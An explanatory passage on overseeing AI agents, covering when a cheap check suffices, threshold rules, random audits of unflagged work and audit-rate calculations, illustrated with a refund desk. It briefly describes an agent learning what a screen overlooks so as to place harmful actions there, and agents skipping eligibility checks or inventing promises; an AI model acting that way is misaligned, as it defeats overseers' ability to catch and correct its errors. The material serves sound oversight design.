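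GPT-4o is an old model, and newer methods search for the fault in a more structured way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, which writes down rules a correct run should satisfy and tests every step against them before a model looks for the fault. *FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depend on which, and reports higher accuracy than earlier methods on Zhang and colleagues' set of failures.

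### When a cheap check is enough

The overseer usually doesn't know whether the work is faulty, and has to decide whether a quick check is enough or a careful one is needed. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best rule has two thresholds if the quick check's scores are calibrated probabilities. The overseer accepts work that scores above the upper threshold, rejects work that scores below the lower one, and checks the rest carefully.

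The thresholds depend on the costs of mistakes. Suppose that approving an improper refund costs as much as 20 careful checks, and refusing a proper one costs as much as five. If the cheap check gives a refund a probability *p* of being proper, the expected costs are:

- 20 × (1 − *p*) for approving it immediately
- 5 × *p* for refusing it immediately
- 1 for checking it carefully

The desk should therefore approve refunds scored above 95%, refuse those scored below 20% and check the others closely. Calibration alone doesn't make the cheap check useful. If 70% of refunds are proper and the check scores every refund at 70%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate proper refunds from improper ones.

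Scores from cheap checks are often miscalibrated in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the thresholds as careful checks reveal mistakes. They tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as a model proposed it. The model solved 44.2% of puzzles when every digit was checked carefully, which took an average of 5.32 careful checks per puzzle. It solved 43.1% with the selective method, which took 2.87, and 33.6% with cheap checks alone. The saving was smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the cheap scores were less decisive. There the model reached 60% accuracy with the selective method and 2 careful checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when careful checks were used throughout.

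### Random audits of work that passed

In all these selective schemes, nobody closely examines work that the coarse screen passes, so the overseer never learns what the screen missed. The screen may even seem to improve as it gets worse, because it sends fewer faults to the careful check. An agent that learns what the screen overlooks can also take its harmful actions where the screen will miss them.

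The remedy is to examine a random sample of the work that passed. Kiyani and colleagues' method does this because the thresholds could otherwise drift until the overseer accepts nearly everything and gets no evidence of its mistakes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) recommends hidden random reviews of unflagged work for the same reason.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use random audits to control the share of errors that escape. Their overseer audits every decision with a confidence score below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. An error found in the random sample raises the threshold sharply, while one found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Over time, the share of errors that escape approaches the chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor. The gap from the target is at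 most

(1/η + 1/γ) / *n*

where η sets the size of the threshold adjustments and *n* is the expected number of errors, including those that escape.

With η at 0.01 and γ at 5%, the share of errors that escape is within 120/*n* of the target after *n* errors. That is 1.2 percentage points after 10,000 errors, but after 100 errors the bound is above 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. If 1% of decisions are wrong, it takes a million decisions to produce 10,000 errors, so the guarantee suits frequent mistakes better than rare disasters. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors. They also assume that the auditor always recognises an error, but the people who approved dangerous commands did not.

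Random audits are most useful against faults that recur. Suppose the overseer audits each run with probability *a* and recognises the fault with probability *d* when it audits a faulty run. If the fault occurs in *m* runs that passed the screen, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *a* × *d*)ᵐ

provided that the audits are independent. With *d* at 80%, this gives:

| Audit rate | Fault occurs once | 10 times | 50 times | 100 times |
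|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.1% | 55.2% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 33.5% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 82.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a 5% audit rate, the refund desk would probably discover that its agent habitually skips the eligibility check, but only after many improper payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for compliance audits, and recommends improving the auditor's accuracy or aiming audits at likely faults before increasing the number of audits. Accuracy matters especially when the auditor misses most faults of a particular kind, as Mohammadi's overseer did with invented promises, catching one in 42. If the agent made such a promise 100 times, an overseer with that catch rate auditing 5% of cases would have only an 11% chance of catching it even once.

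A team can also use the share of faulty work to work out how many audits it needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that if 25% of audits would reveal a failure, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% would, the same calculation gives 459, so at low failure rates the paper recommends also using signs of risk to choose what to audit.

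A team should set its audit rate in advance, because penalties for faults can't replace a fixed rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* models oversight as a game and finds that a larger penalty leads the auditor to audit less but doesn't make the judged system behave well more often, because the auditor is free to cut back when audits seem less worthwhile.

Random audits at any realistic rate can't protect against a fault that does serious harm the first time it occurs. At a 5% rate, the overseer would have a 1 in 20 chance of examining a single disastrous payment, and by then the money would be gone. The desk therefore needs to check every payment above a certain size before it goes out, and can audit smaller ones at random.
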